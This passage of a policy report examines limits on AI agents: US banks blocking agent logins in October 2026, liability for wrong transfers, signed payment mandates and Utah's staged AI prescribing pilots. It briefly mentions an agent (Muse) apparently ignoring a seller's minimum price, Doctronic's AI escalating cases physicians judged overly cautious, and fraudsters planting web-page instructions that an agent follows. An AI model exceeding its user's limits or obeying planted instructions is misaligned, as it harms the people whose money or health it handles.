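A sale would then usually need one prompt before the buyer sets out. Software outside the agent would have to enforce the minimum price, since Muse apparently did not apply the one it had. Enforcement is easy when an offer arrives as a number in a form, but harder in free-text chat, where the software has to recognise that "sure, 40 works" is an acceptance.

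Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends rules of this kind to ordinary users. The dot may draft emails but must not send one until the user has approved the exact wording and recipients, and approval of one message does not extend to the next. It must not make commitments without asking. A budget limits spending but does not authorise a purchase. These rules are clear, but few people will think of all of them before something goes wrong, which is a reason for companies to make them defaults.

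Yan suggests products could also help users write rules gradually. Before someone chooses "ask", the screen could show examples of the prompts that would follow and estimate their number. For reversible steps, the product could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel. After several approvals of messages to the same recipient, it could offer to allow that recipient while still asking about new ones. This narrower permission relies on decisions the user has already made about real messages, whereas Robb had to choose before he had seen any. But if the user approved those messages without reading them, careless answers would become a permanent rule.

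For the insurance appeal, the patient could deny the agent access to medical correspondence unrelated to her claim and have all its permissions expire when the appeal ends. She would not need one rule for all messages, because a reminder to her doctor's office about a missing record is very different from a letter that sets out her case.

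## Moving money: American banks and outside agents in October 2026

Approval prompts and standing permissions govern what an agent may do for its user, but other parties can still refuse to deal with the agent, as several of the largest American banks did in October 2026.

On October 13, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon said on an earnings call that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. A day later Rick Wurster, head of the brokerage firm Charles Schwab, told analysts that his firm was blocking unauthorised agents that try to log in for clients. Pan (2026) quotes both men in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*. On October 16, Citigroup said that outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its platforms. Wells Fargo instead changed its online terms so that, from November 24, customers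 who use an agent do so at their own risk. According to the National Law Review (2026), these moves appear to have been prompted by Meta's launch of Muse a few weeks earlier, which raised the prospect of people giving an agent their banking password and asking it to manage their cash.

### What each bank blocks

| Institution | What it blocks | What it still permits | Who bears a loss under its terms |
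|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents that log in with a customer's password | Reading account data through approved services such as Plaid | The customer |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents that log in for clients | Reading balances and research, through connections it is developing | No rule in its October statements |
| Citigroup | Agent logins and transactions on its platforms | Limited reading through approved services | The customer |
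| Wells Fargo | Nothing outright, but it may restrict particular tools | Agent use, including transactions | The customer |
| Bank of America | Agents acting inside customer accounts | Reading balances through authorised services | The customer, after sharing a password |

Gulf News reports that Morgan Stanley also blocks outside agents from its platforms, although a spokesperson said the bank had not observed any rogue agents there. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise any money that leaves an account. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that his bank is also developing rules on who should pay when an agent makes an unintended payment.

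The terms on losses are broad. Under Citi's agreement from November, which More describes in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, the bank may treat an agent's action as the customer's own even if the agent misunderstood her or exceeded its authority, and it accepts no duty to investigate, subject to applicable law. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* notes that Citi's own AI tools are exempt. JPMorgan has a similar rule, but reports disagree about when it starts. More gives October 27, 2026, and the National Law Review gives January 1, 2027. Wells Fargo's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), uses more cautious wording, saying that requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

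Reports also differ on how often Schwab blocks agents. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* quotes Wurster as saying "tens and twenties" each week. The National Law Review gives 10 to 20 times a week, while PYMNTS writes of dozens. These are probably different readings of the same remark. Wurster called the numbers relatively small, and any of them is tiny for a firm that holds $13.3 trillion for its clients, but Schwab can only count the agents it recognises.

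### Why a password gives the agent too much

A bank identifies an online customer by her username, her password and perhaps a code sent to her phone. An agent that logs in with these looks like the customer. It has all her permissions, with no separate limits, and the bank's log records its actions as hers. The bank can't distinguish a payment she requested from one the agent made after misreading a web page. The bank also can't let the agent view the account without letting it make payments, because the same login allows both.

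An approved connection can let an agent see an account without letting it move money. The customer logs in with the bank directly and agrees to what a named service may see. The bank then gives the service a token, a code that works only for those permissions, so the service never needs her password. If the token covers only balances and past transactions, a request to send money fails whatever the agent's instructions were. The customer can also cancel the token without changing her password.

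Schwab plans to build its connections with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. As IBTimes UK explains, the permissions Schwab grants determine whether a connection is read-only, not the standard itself.

Banks already make this distinction for people. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) lets an account owner appoint a delegate with a separate login and either "View Only" or "View and Transact" rights. A bookkeeper with view-only rights can check whether a bill has been paid but can't pay it. An agent that uses the owner's password has no such restriction.

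Paying through an outside agent is therefore unavailable to JPMorgan customers. The patient's agent could use an approved connection to check whether her $25 review fee had left the account, but she would have to send the money herself.

The block is incomplete because an agent that looks like the customer is hard to detect. Gulf News, citing Axios, reports that some banks had found agents operating inside accounts, and that agents had also contacted customer service centres, which are another route into accounts. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal to companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would help banks recognise agents that send the signal, but criminals could leave it out.

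### Who pays for a wrong transfer

Suppose the patient asks her agent to pay a $250 hospital bill from her checking account, and it sends $2,500 to the wrong payee. If a thief had stolen her password and sent the same amount, federal law would limit her loss to $50, provided she reported it within two days of discovering it. Because her own agent made the mistake, she may lose the full $2,500 unless the recipient returns it.

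The $50 limit comes from Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including debit card payments. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade association of retail banks, explains in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that the limit rises to $500 if the customer misses the two-day deadline but reports within 60 days. After 60 days there is no cap. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, says in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) that the bank can't increase the customer's liability because she was careless.

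These limits protect her only if the transfer was unauthorised. The regulation defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the customer starts, without actual authority and without any benefit to her. It excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave an "access device" to, unless she has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. An access device is a card, code or other means of access to the account, and Wells Fargo's May agreement explicitly includes a username and password. Because the patient gave her password to an agent, its transfers may count as authorised, even those she didn't want.

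The rule is hard to apply to agents because CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. One possible reading is that the company running the agent received the password, so the exclusion applies. Another is that the agent is the customer's own tool, so nobody else started the transfer. The patient loses under both readings, and to win she would probably have to argue that giving software a password for a limited purpose is different from giving it to a person.

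Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines use as unauthorised only if the person using the card lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority is what others can reasonably infer from the cardholder's conduct, so saving a card in an agent's account might be enough to create it. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear at best how this applies to agents.

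Card networks voluntarily give customers more protection than the law requires, including no liability for unauthorised transactions and additional rights to reverse a charge. New payment systems may offer less protection. If an agent chooses the cheapest way to pay, such as a transfer of digital currency, its user could lose these protections without noticing.

The CFPB says a bank's agreement violates the law behind Regulation E if it restricts a customer's rights under that law. Citi's terms also make customers responsible when an AI tool leaks their login details. But under the CFPB's guidance, a transfer is unauthorised if a customer shares her details with a third party and a hacker then steals them from that party's systems. The guidance gives merchants, lenders and employers as examples and predates today's agents, but its reasoning seems to apply to AI companies too. A Citi customer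 whose details were stolen from an AI company in this way would have a good argument for a refund.

Her position is weaker if, instead of stealing the password, a fraudster plants instructions on a web page and the agent follows them. The fraudster caused the transfer, but the customer had deliberately given access to the agent that made it. The guidance does not address this case.

The rules for withdrawing an agent's access are also unsettled. Under Regulation E, a customer ends a person's authority by notifying the bank. Wells Fargo's new terms also require the customer to withdraw the agent's access in time and keep proof, according to *Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. The bank explains that customers can withdraw access outside its systems, where it can't always see the change. If a customer has notified the bank and has proof, but the agent keeps making transfers,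 it is doubtful that the terms could make her pay, since the regulation treats transfers after notice as unauthorised.

*AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that lawyers expect disputes over agents to test the consumer protection laws in court. According to the National Law Review, regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and indicated that the rules on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. A separate federal rule on access to bank data is unfinished. A court blocked enforcement of the 2024 version, and the CFPB is reconsidering who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access.

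Making the customer pay gives her a reason to choose an agent carefully. But she can't inspect or repair the agent, while the company that makes it can. A bank's terms with its customer don't make that company pay anything, so Bank of America's attempt to agree on rules with agent developers seems a better starting point.

### The banks' financial interest

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents from moving money. Checking accounts in the United States pay about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%, a difference of $320 to $490 a year on $10,000. An agent that kept moving spare cash to the best rate would earn the customer this extra interest and leave the bank with fewer low-interest deposits to lend. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned of an "agentic bank run". By one estimate cited by the National Law Review,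 the cost to banks would be $47 billion a year. If that cost were all extra interest, it would correspond to roughly $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in deposits.

The banks are also building their own tools. Schwab has an assistant called Charley, and JPMorgan is developing Smart Cash to move customers' spare money automatically, PYMNTS reports. A customer may get similar automation from her bank, but the bank would choose which accounts the tool compares.

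Charlie Scharf, who heads Wells Fargo, called this fear "completely overdone", because people can already move their money to a better rate online. They can, but many don't, and an agent would do it without being reminded. Scharf's view fits his bank's decision to allow agents.

In October, Gulf News reported no confirmed cases of customers losing money through the activity that Reuters and Axios described. This doesn't show that agents are safe with money, because few people seem to use them for banking. An analyst at the research firm Forrester, quoted by Realtid, says most people don't even know what agents are.

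The investor David Sacks argued that most of the reported activity was customers sharing their own passwords, which may break a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack. TheBlaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes his view that banks should support agents that follow the user's directions. He cites American Express, an authorised connection in Muse that lets users grant, limit and withdraw access. He also calls read-only access a sensible interim step and treats full access with a password as a different category of risk, so he and the banks largely agree about passwords. It is harder to say whether banks will eventually offer a safe way for outside agents to make payments.

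### Approving one exact payment

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, lets an agent help with a purchase but leaves the payment decision to the user. It shows her the items and the total, requires a face or fingerprint check, and then issues a payment token in place of her card details.

The biometric check is better evidence of who approved the purchase than a click in a chat window. It probably would not have stopped people in Yan's experiment from agreeing to a lounge pass they hadn't requested, although a clear total makes a wrong amount easier to notice.

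Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records what the user authorised in digitally signed statements called mandates. The user's device signs a mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered it. If the user is present for the purchase, she signs a cart mandate with the exact items and price. If the agent will make the purchase later, she signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The card network and the bank then receive a payment mandate showing that an agent was involved.

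An approval for one payment should be valid only for that payment. Before sending the money, the system compares the payment with the approved details and refuses it if they differ. At a minimum, the approval should fix four things:

- The amount. If a $25 fee becomes $45 because the page adds a service charge, the patient has not approved the extra $20.
- The payee. Otherwise a fraudster could replace the reviewer's account number after she has checked it.
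- The time. An approval that she gave last week may no longer make sense if she has since paid the fee by other means.
- A number that works only once. If the page freezes and the agent tries again, the first approval can't authorise a second payment.

European rules on online payments already apply part of this idea. The code that authenticates a payment is tied to its amount and payee, and becomes invalid if either changes.

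A mandate for a later purchase has to leave some details open. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of asking an agent to buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. A signed mandate can prove that the price was under $500 but not that the agent chose the best laptop. With looser conditions, the mandate works more like a standing permission and has the same weaknesses.

A mandate also doesn't decide who pays for a mistake. A customer could use it as strong evidence that an agent had exceeded her limit, but her bank might still refuse a refund if its terms make her responsible for everything the agent does. To prevent that, card networks or lawmakers would have to make the signed limit binding on the bank.

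The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, has a framework that covers authorising, recording and escalating agents' actions. A payment needs all three. If a hospital changes its bank details after the patient has approved a bill, the old approval should lapse, the log should show both sets of details, and a person should find out why they changed. Asking the patient to approve the new details isn't enough, because she probably can't check them.

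### From reading a balance to taking out a loan

The evidence supports different controls for different financial steps:

| Step | Control |
|---|---|
| Read a balance | A read-only connection that the customer approves once and can cancel, with a log |
| Compare products | No confirmation, but an explanation of rates, fees and any payment the agent's maker receives |
| Prepare a payment | A log, provided the agent has no means of sending the payment |
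| Pay a known payee under a limit | A standing permission with a limit that the bank enforces, followed by a notice |
| Pay a new payee | Confirmation of the exact payee and amount, with an identity check and an expiry time |
| Invest or borrow | Unavailable to outside agents for now, except for preparing the documents |

The case for read-only access is strong, since even the banks that block agents allow it. It still reduces the customer's privacy, so the customer should be able to limit the connection to one account and a recent period.

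Comparing products commits the user to nothing, but the agent's maker may earn money from some of them. Human agents ordinarily have to disclose such conflicts and obtain consent, and the Consumer Bankers Association warns that it is unclear whether these duties apply to AI agents. An explanation is therefore more useful at this step than a confirmation prompt. The user should also check the interest rate and any withdrawal restrictions at their source before acting on the comparison.

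Preparing a payment is safe only if a technical barrier separates it from sending one, which a shared password does not provide.

For known payees, a payment limit works better than a confirmation prompt. Suppose an agent pays an electricity bill each month, the bank rejects anything above $150, and one payment in a thousand is wrong. A customer who caught every mistake would save an average of at most 15 cents per prompt, the value of about nine seconds of her time at $60 an hour. The bank should enforce the limit because an agent may ignore it, as Muse apparently did with a seller's minimum price. No experiment has directly compared such limits with prompts for real payments, so this recommendation rests mainly on the arithmetic.

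Payments to a new payee should require the customer's confirmation because a wrong account number can send the whole amount to a stranger. If one in a hundred $5,000 payments has a mistake and customers catch half of the mistakes when prompted, each prompt prevents an average loss of $25. Consumers also want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase, according to PYMNTS. Confirmation alone is weak protection against a convincing fraud, so the bank should check the payee's name separately for large amounts.

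Borrowing creates an obligation that can last for years, and many laws require the lender to give the borrower disclosures. These laws do not address whether the lender can meet that requirement by giving the disclosures only to the borrower's agent, which is a good reason to leave the final step to the borrower. The case for doing the same with investing is weaker, because people already make automatic monthly purchases. A small, fixed investment plan could follow the same rules as payments to a known payee, but an agent that chooses its own trades can lose far more money than one that gets an electricity payment wrong.

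Banks have a stronger commercial reason to resist transfers of spare cash to a customer's own account at another bank than any other payment. Such a transfer is also one of the safest payments, because the money still belongs to the customer and she can usually send it back. It fits the rule for payments to a known payee under a limit. If banks build secure connections for agents but still exclude these transfers, security will be a much less convincing explanation.

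## Prescribing medicines: Utah's pilots

By law, normally only doctors, physician assistants and some nurse practitioners can prescribe medicines, so this step is unavailable to an AI. In 2026 Utah made exceptions for a few companies. Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions since January, Legion Health later began doing the same for psychiatric drugs, and on October 5 Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Each pilot starts with physicians approving every prescription and then reduces their review in stages.

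### How the state sets its rules aside

The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can offer a company a regulatory mitigation agreement, in which the state promises not to enforce certain rules for a limited time while it gathers data. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that normally enforces those rules must also sign. For prescriptions, that is the Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for up to 12 months, with at most two one-year extensions. The office can end an agreement at any time, and signing one doesn't certify the product.

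Doctronic's contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, was signed in October 2025 despite its title. It lets the company's AI send a renewal authorisation directly to a pharmacist. Utah's licensing division agrees not to pursue the company for this, or a clinician whose only part in the renewal is to be its named prescriber, but patients keep their right to sue.

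Doctronic's terms of service weakened that right by denying liability for malpractice and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Nolla's later contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids user terms that limit the company's liability for harm from its AI.

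### Three agreements compared

Under the agreement, a Doctronic renewal has five steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine.
2. The AI checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician.
3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests.
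4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates.
5. In the first stage, a physician reviews the recommendation before the pharmacy receives it. In later stages, it goes straight to the pharmacy.

Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Legion serves a narrower group of patients. They must be stable, have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist and not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Nolla's AI has a harder task because no clinician has made a diagnosis. The patient answers a medical questionnaire and photographs her face. The AI then scores the acne and picks a treatment from a fixed list.

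| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Renewing about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days | Renewing psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants | Diagnosing mild to moderate acne and prescribing eight creams and gels |
| Unavailable | New prescriptions, dose changes, controlled substances, injectables | New prescriptions, dose changes, controlled substances, antipsychotics | Oral acne drugs, hormonal treatments, controlled substances |
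| Sent to a person or blocked | Cases outside guidelines, conflicting information, possible complications | Suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects, pregnancy | Severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding, organ impairment, age under 18 |
| Reports to the state | Monthly: renewals accepted and denied, agreement with physicians, complaints, harms | Monthly, with similar contents | Monthly and quarterly, plus serious incidents within 24 hours |
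| Approval before issue | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Review of every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Samples | 5–10% a month | Random, monthly | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed "hard stop" |

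Patients in all three pilots can ask for a human at any point. The Legion figures come from a fact sheet by the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla's case counts come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), and the rest of its schedule comes from the state. A hard stop is a rule the AI may not override, such as the exclusion of pregnant patients.

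Press accounts of the later stages differ from the state's description and the agreement. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews for Nolla and then weekly samples, but the state describes weekly reviews and then monthly samples. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in its second stage. The agreement requires a physician to check every case in that stage, which means 1,000 patients' renewals instead of about 100.

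Legion's AI can disagree with the physicians at most four times in 250 cases to exceed 98%, and at most nine times in the next 1,000 to exceed 99%. Nolla's 95% threshold is lower, and testing fewer patients makes it easier to pass by luck. If the state applied it to the first 100 patients alone, an AI with a true disagreement rate of 8% would still have about an 18% chance of passing. The state describes the test as covering "hundreds of cases", which would make a lucky pass less likely but is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients.

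Doctronic also has to log every decision point for later review. But the same agreement exempts its AI from the telehealth rule that requires providers to create medical records and make them available to the patient. Regulators can therefore reconstruct a renewal more easily than the patient can. Before the process starts, the patient learns that she is dealing with an AI, how the company will use her data and where she can complain.

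### Doctronic's first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* presents them as broad agreement between physicians and the AI. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious. Multiplying these figures gives the shares of all cases:

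| AI's decision | Physician's view | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5% |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6.5% |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 8.7% |

The AI and the first physician therefore agreed in about 85% of all cases. In 6.5% of cases, the AI recommended renewal when the physician wanted more information. Physicians wanted more information in 25.8% of all cases, so the AI failed to escalate about a quarter of the cases they thought needed it.

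The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report written after three months, states that Doctronic's analyses rated the risk in reported disagreements as minor to moderate at most, so the disagreements don't mean that a quarter of those patients were in danger. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But at that stage a physician approved every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so the clean record reflects the combined work of the AI and the physicians and is little evidence of how the AI would do alone.

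A second physician also reviewed the disputed renewals. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable blog post, highlights that in 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians agreed with the AI. Both objected in 2.2% of all cases. But the second physician saw only recommendations that the first had questioned, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician would probably have objected to some of the other 91% too.

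Agreement between physicians is a fairer benchmark for the AI. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The slides don't give the rates.

The choice of measure could decide whether an AI advances. With 91% agreement, Doctronic would miss both Legion's and Nolla's thresholds for leaving the first stage, while with 97% it would pass Nolla's but miss Legion's. Nolla's first stage is stricter in another way, since both physicians must approve a prescription before it goes out.

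Doctronic's physicians did all the reviews behind these results, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Some reviewers may also have approved by habit, as many of Anthropic's testers seem to have done. The state had begun an independent review, but in the pilot's seventh month that review was still under way and Doctronic was still in its first stage.

The results look worse compared with what officials and the company said before the launch. A state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations had matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). Doctronic's proposal to the state attributes this figure to a study of 500 urgent-care visits. The study's authors included both of the company's founders. The AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of the visits, but its leading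 diagnosis matched in only 81%.

Urgent care usually begins with a new complaint, while a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment still suits the patient. The fall from 99% to 91% therefore shows that the 99% was a poor forecast for renewals, not that the AI got worse. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the study had nevertheless impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce overcautious escalations (8.7%) but probably increase premature recommendations (6.5%), unless the AI also became better at telling which cases need escalation. Agreement rates measured before such a change don't apply to the changed system, so the state should restart the count.

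### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on physicians' licences, learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. In a letter of April 20, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the program's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued mainly that a refill is a clinical decision, in which someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose and ask whether the medicine still works. Without this review, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. At a meeting in March, the board's chair, Alan Smith, had feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

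The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician already approved every renewal and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Physician approval of every renewal is a good reason not to stop the first stage. It doesn't settle whether prescriptions should later go out before a physician has seen them, and the original agreement didn't require Doctronic to reach any particular rate of agreement with physicians before that happened.

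The office addressed the medical problem in its memo two weeks later. A record of dispensed drugs may not show that a patient has developed kidney disease or become pregnant, but her full health record might. The AI also can't examine her. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI can't.

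The office replied that ordinary practice also falls short. Clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Ordinary practice is the right comparison because the alternative to an AI renewal is often a hurried human one. But the office accepted that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats. It recommended that the company encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video visit, and record why they decline.

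The memo also casts doubt on the office's assurance that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. It proposes requiring current test results before Doctronic renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. For the blood thinners, it would also have the AI ask about bleeding and recent or planned surgery before every refill and refer any "yes" to a physician. The state has since removed two other drugs from the list: butalbital, found in some headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

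The board has gained more influence since then. It now has a working group that meets regularly with the office, and Nolla met with the board before receiving approval. A physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, HealthDay reports.

The American Medical Association, the largest association of American physicians, still objects to the principle. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools can help but shouldn't practise medicine alone. He would hold the tools to the same high standards as people, and he doubts they can meet those standards. The association has also insisted that renewing a prescription isn't a formality, according to The Insider's summary of an Associated Press report, *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*.

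Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor who sits on Utah's advisory group for AI in healthcare, is more concerned with what happens when something goes wrong. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), she says it is unclear whether the company behind an AI will have the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has yet asked the courts to decide. Utah requires the companies to carry malpractice insurance for their AI or to self-insure. This makes money more likely to be available, but a patient may still have to establish who owes it.

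Mello has also pointed to the risk that the pilots will widen in scope, and the companies' plans support her concern. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes. Nolla is exploring birth control, and its chief medical adviser would like to treat patients from the age of 13, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The state's slides mention about 40 new pilot proposals. In October the state approved two more pilots alongside Nolla's, for refills and pelvic floor therapy, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. Good results with acne creams would be weak evidence for any of these extensions.

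### The shortage of care

The best argument for the pilots is that many patients would otherwise wait for treatment or go without. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties lack primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The office's memo cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the Department of Commerce says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care. For skin problems, Nolla reports an average wait of 61 days and 11 counties without a dermatologist. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may be safer getting an imperfect renewal today than waiting until next month for a careful one.

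It is less clear how much of this problem the pilots can solve. The companies and the state cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. That estimate includes deaths among people who forget, stop because of side effects or can't afford the drug. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and he includes cost in that share. After three months the office had anecdotes about convenience but no robust evidence of benefit. The pilots need to count the patients who would otherwise have missed doses, as well as the renewals the AI got right.

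The shortage is a strong reason to let an AI collect the history and prepare a renewal, which already saves physicians time in the first stage. Removing the physician's approval saves more time, but only that extra saving should count as a reason to accept the added risk.

### What a few hundred cases can show

Staged review is good at finding common errors. If the AI makes a particular mistake in one case out of 20, a physician who checks 250 cases can expect to see it about 12 times. If it makes the mistake in one case out of 1,000, the chance that the mistake occurs at all in those 250 is only about 22%.

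The same limit applies to harm. Suppose each prescription has a probability p of seriously harming the patient. The chance that n prescriptions in a row cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three.

| Cases without serious harm | Rate of harm still possible |
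|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If none of Nolla's first 500 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 people in 10,000. Physicians approve the first 100 prescriptions before they are issued and may stop the harmful ones, so only the other 400 test the AI's own decisions. Based on those 400 alone, the rate could be as high as 0.75%.

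The most likely side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling, and some of the creams are available without a prescription. These facts are a better reason to expect few serious harms than a clean record in 500 cases. Doctronic can't make this argument for its whole list of drugs. If its first 1,250 patients each renewed one drug, there would be fewer than seven patients per drug on average, so a good overall result could hide a problem with a blood thinner. The state's later rule of 250 prescriptions for each drug group is an improvement, although a group can still contain drugs with very different risks.

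Monthly samples are weaker still. If there were ten bad prescriptions, a 10% sample would have a 65% chance of including at least one. There would have to be 29 for that chance to reach 95%, or 59 with a 5% sample. The state could get more from the same number of reviews by checking every renewal of the riskier drugs and fewer renewals of allergy tablets.

A reviewer also sees mainly what the AI has collected. If a patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis, the renewal may look correct to both the AI and the physician, and their agreement counts as a success. Finding these errors requires outside information, such as hospital records or a call to the patient some weeks later. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients could help. Nolla must also report severe adverse events within 24 hours, after which a physician again has to approve every prescription. This safeguard is useful, but it depends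 on someone noticing the harm and connecting it with the prescription.

Reviewing prescriptions after they are issued therefore works better for some drugs than others. If a physician rejects an acne gel at the end of the week, the patient can stop using it and will probably recover from any irritation. But a patient taking a blood thinner she should have stopped may have a bleed before a physician reviews the prescription. The office's rule is to be less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo. By that standard, some of Doctronic's renewals are riskier than Nolla's first prescriptions, even though a doctor once approved the drug.

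### Information, bookings, records and prescriptions

A patient who asks an agent to "sort out my medication" might be delegating several steps that come before any prescription. One is finding medical information, such as reading about side effects or comparing treatments. The agent can do this without confirmation, provided the patient checks with a pharmacist or doctor before stopping a drug or changing its dose based on what it found.

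Booking an appointment commits her to little if she can cancel for free, so a standing permission with limits on time, place and cost is enough. The agent should still ask before giving up an existing appointment, because she might have to wait two months for another. It also should not treat an urgent symptom as a scheduling task.

An agent needs the patient's confirmation each time it shares her records with a clinic or company, just as it does when sending them to an insurer, and the request must show the recipient and the pages. Nolla's agreement bars the company from selling patients' data and requires the patient's explicit consent or instruction to share it with anyone outside a short list of recipients, such as pharmacies and regulators. A patient who keeps her full record from Doctronic protects her privacy but makes the AI less likely to detect that a drug no longer suits her. The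 request should include this information so that she can read it before she chooses.

Prescribing should remain unavailable to general-purpose agents. For specialised systems, the evidence so far supports having a physician approve prescriptions for most drugs before they are issued, and review them afterwards for a short list of drugs with mild, reversible side effects. Clinicians should continue to handle controlled substances, dose changes and unstable patients. The patient's confirmation can't replace the physician's, because patients usually can't judge drug interactions.

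The patient's answers matter more than her approval because the assessment depends on them. If she lets her personal agent complete the questionnaire, it might report no new symptoms only because she hasn't mentioned any in her emails. The agent can fill in her address and list of medicines, but she should answer the questions about how she feels.

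## Signing and filing: legal work done with AI

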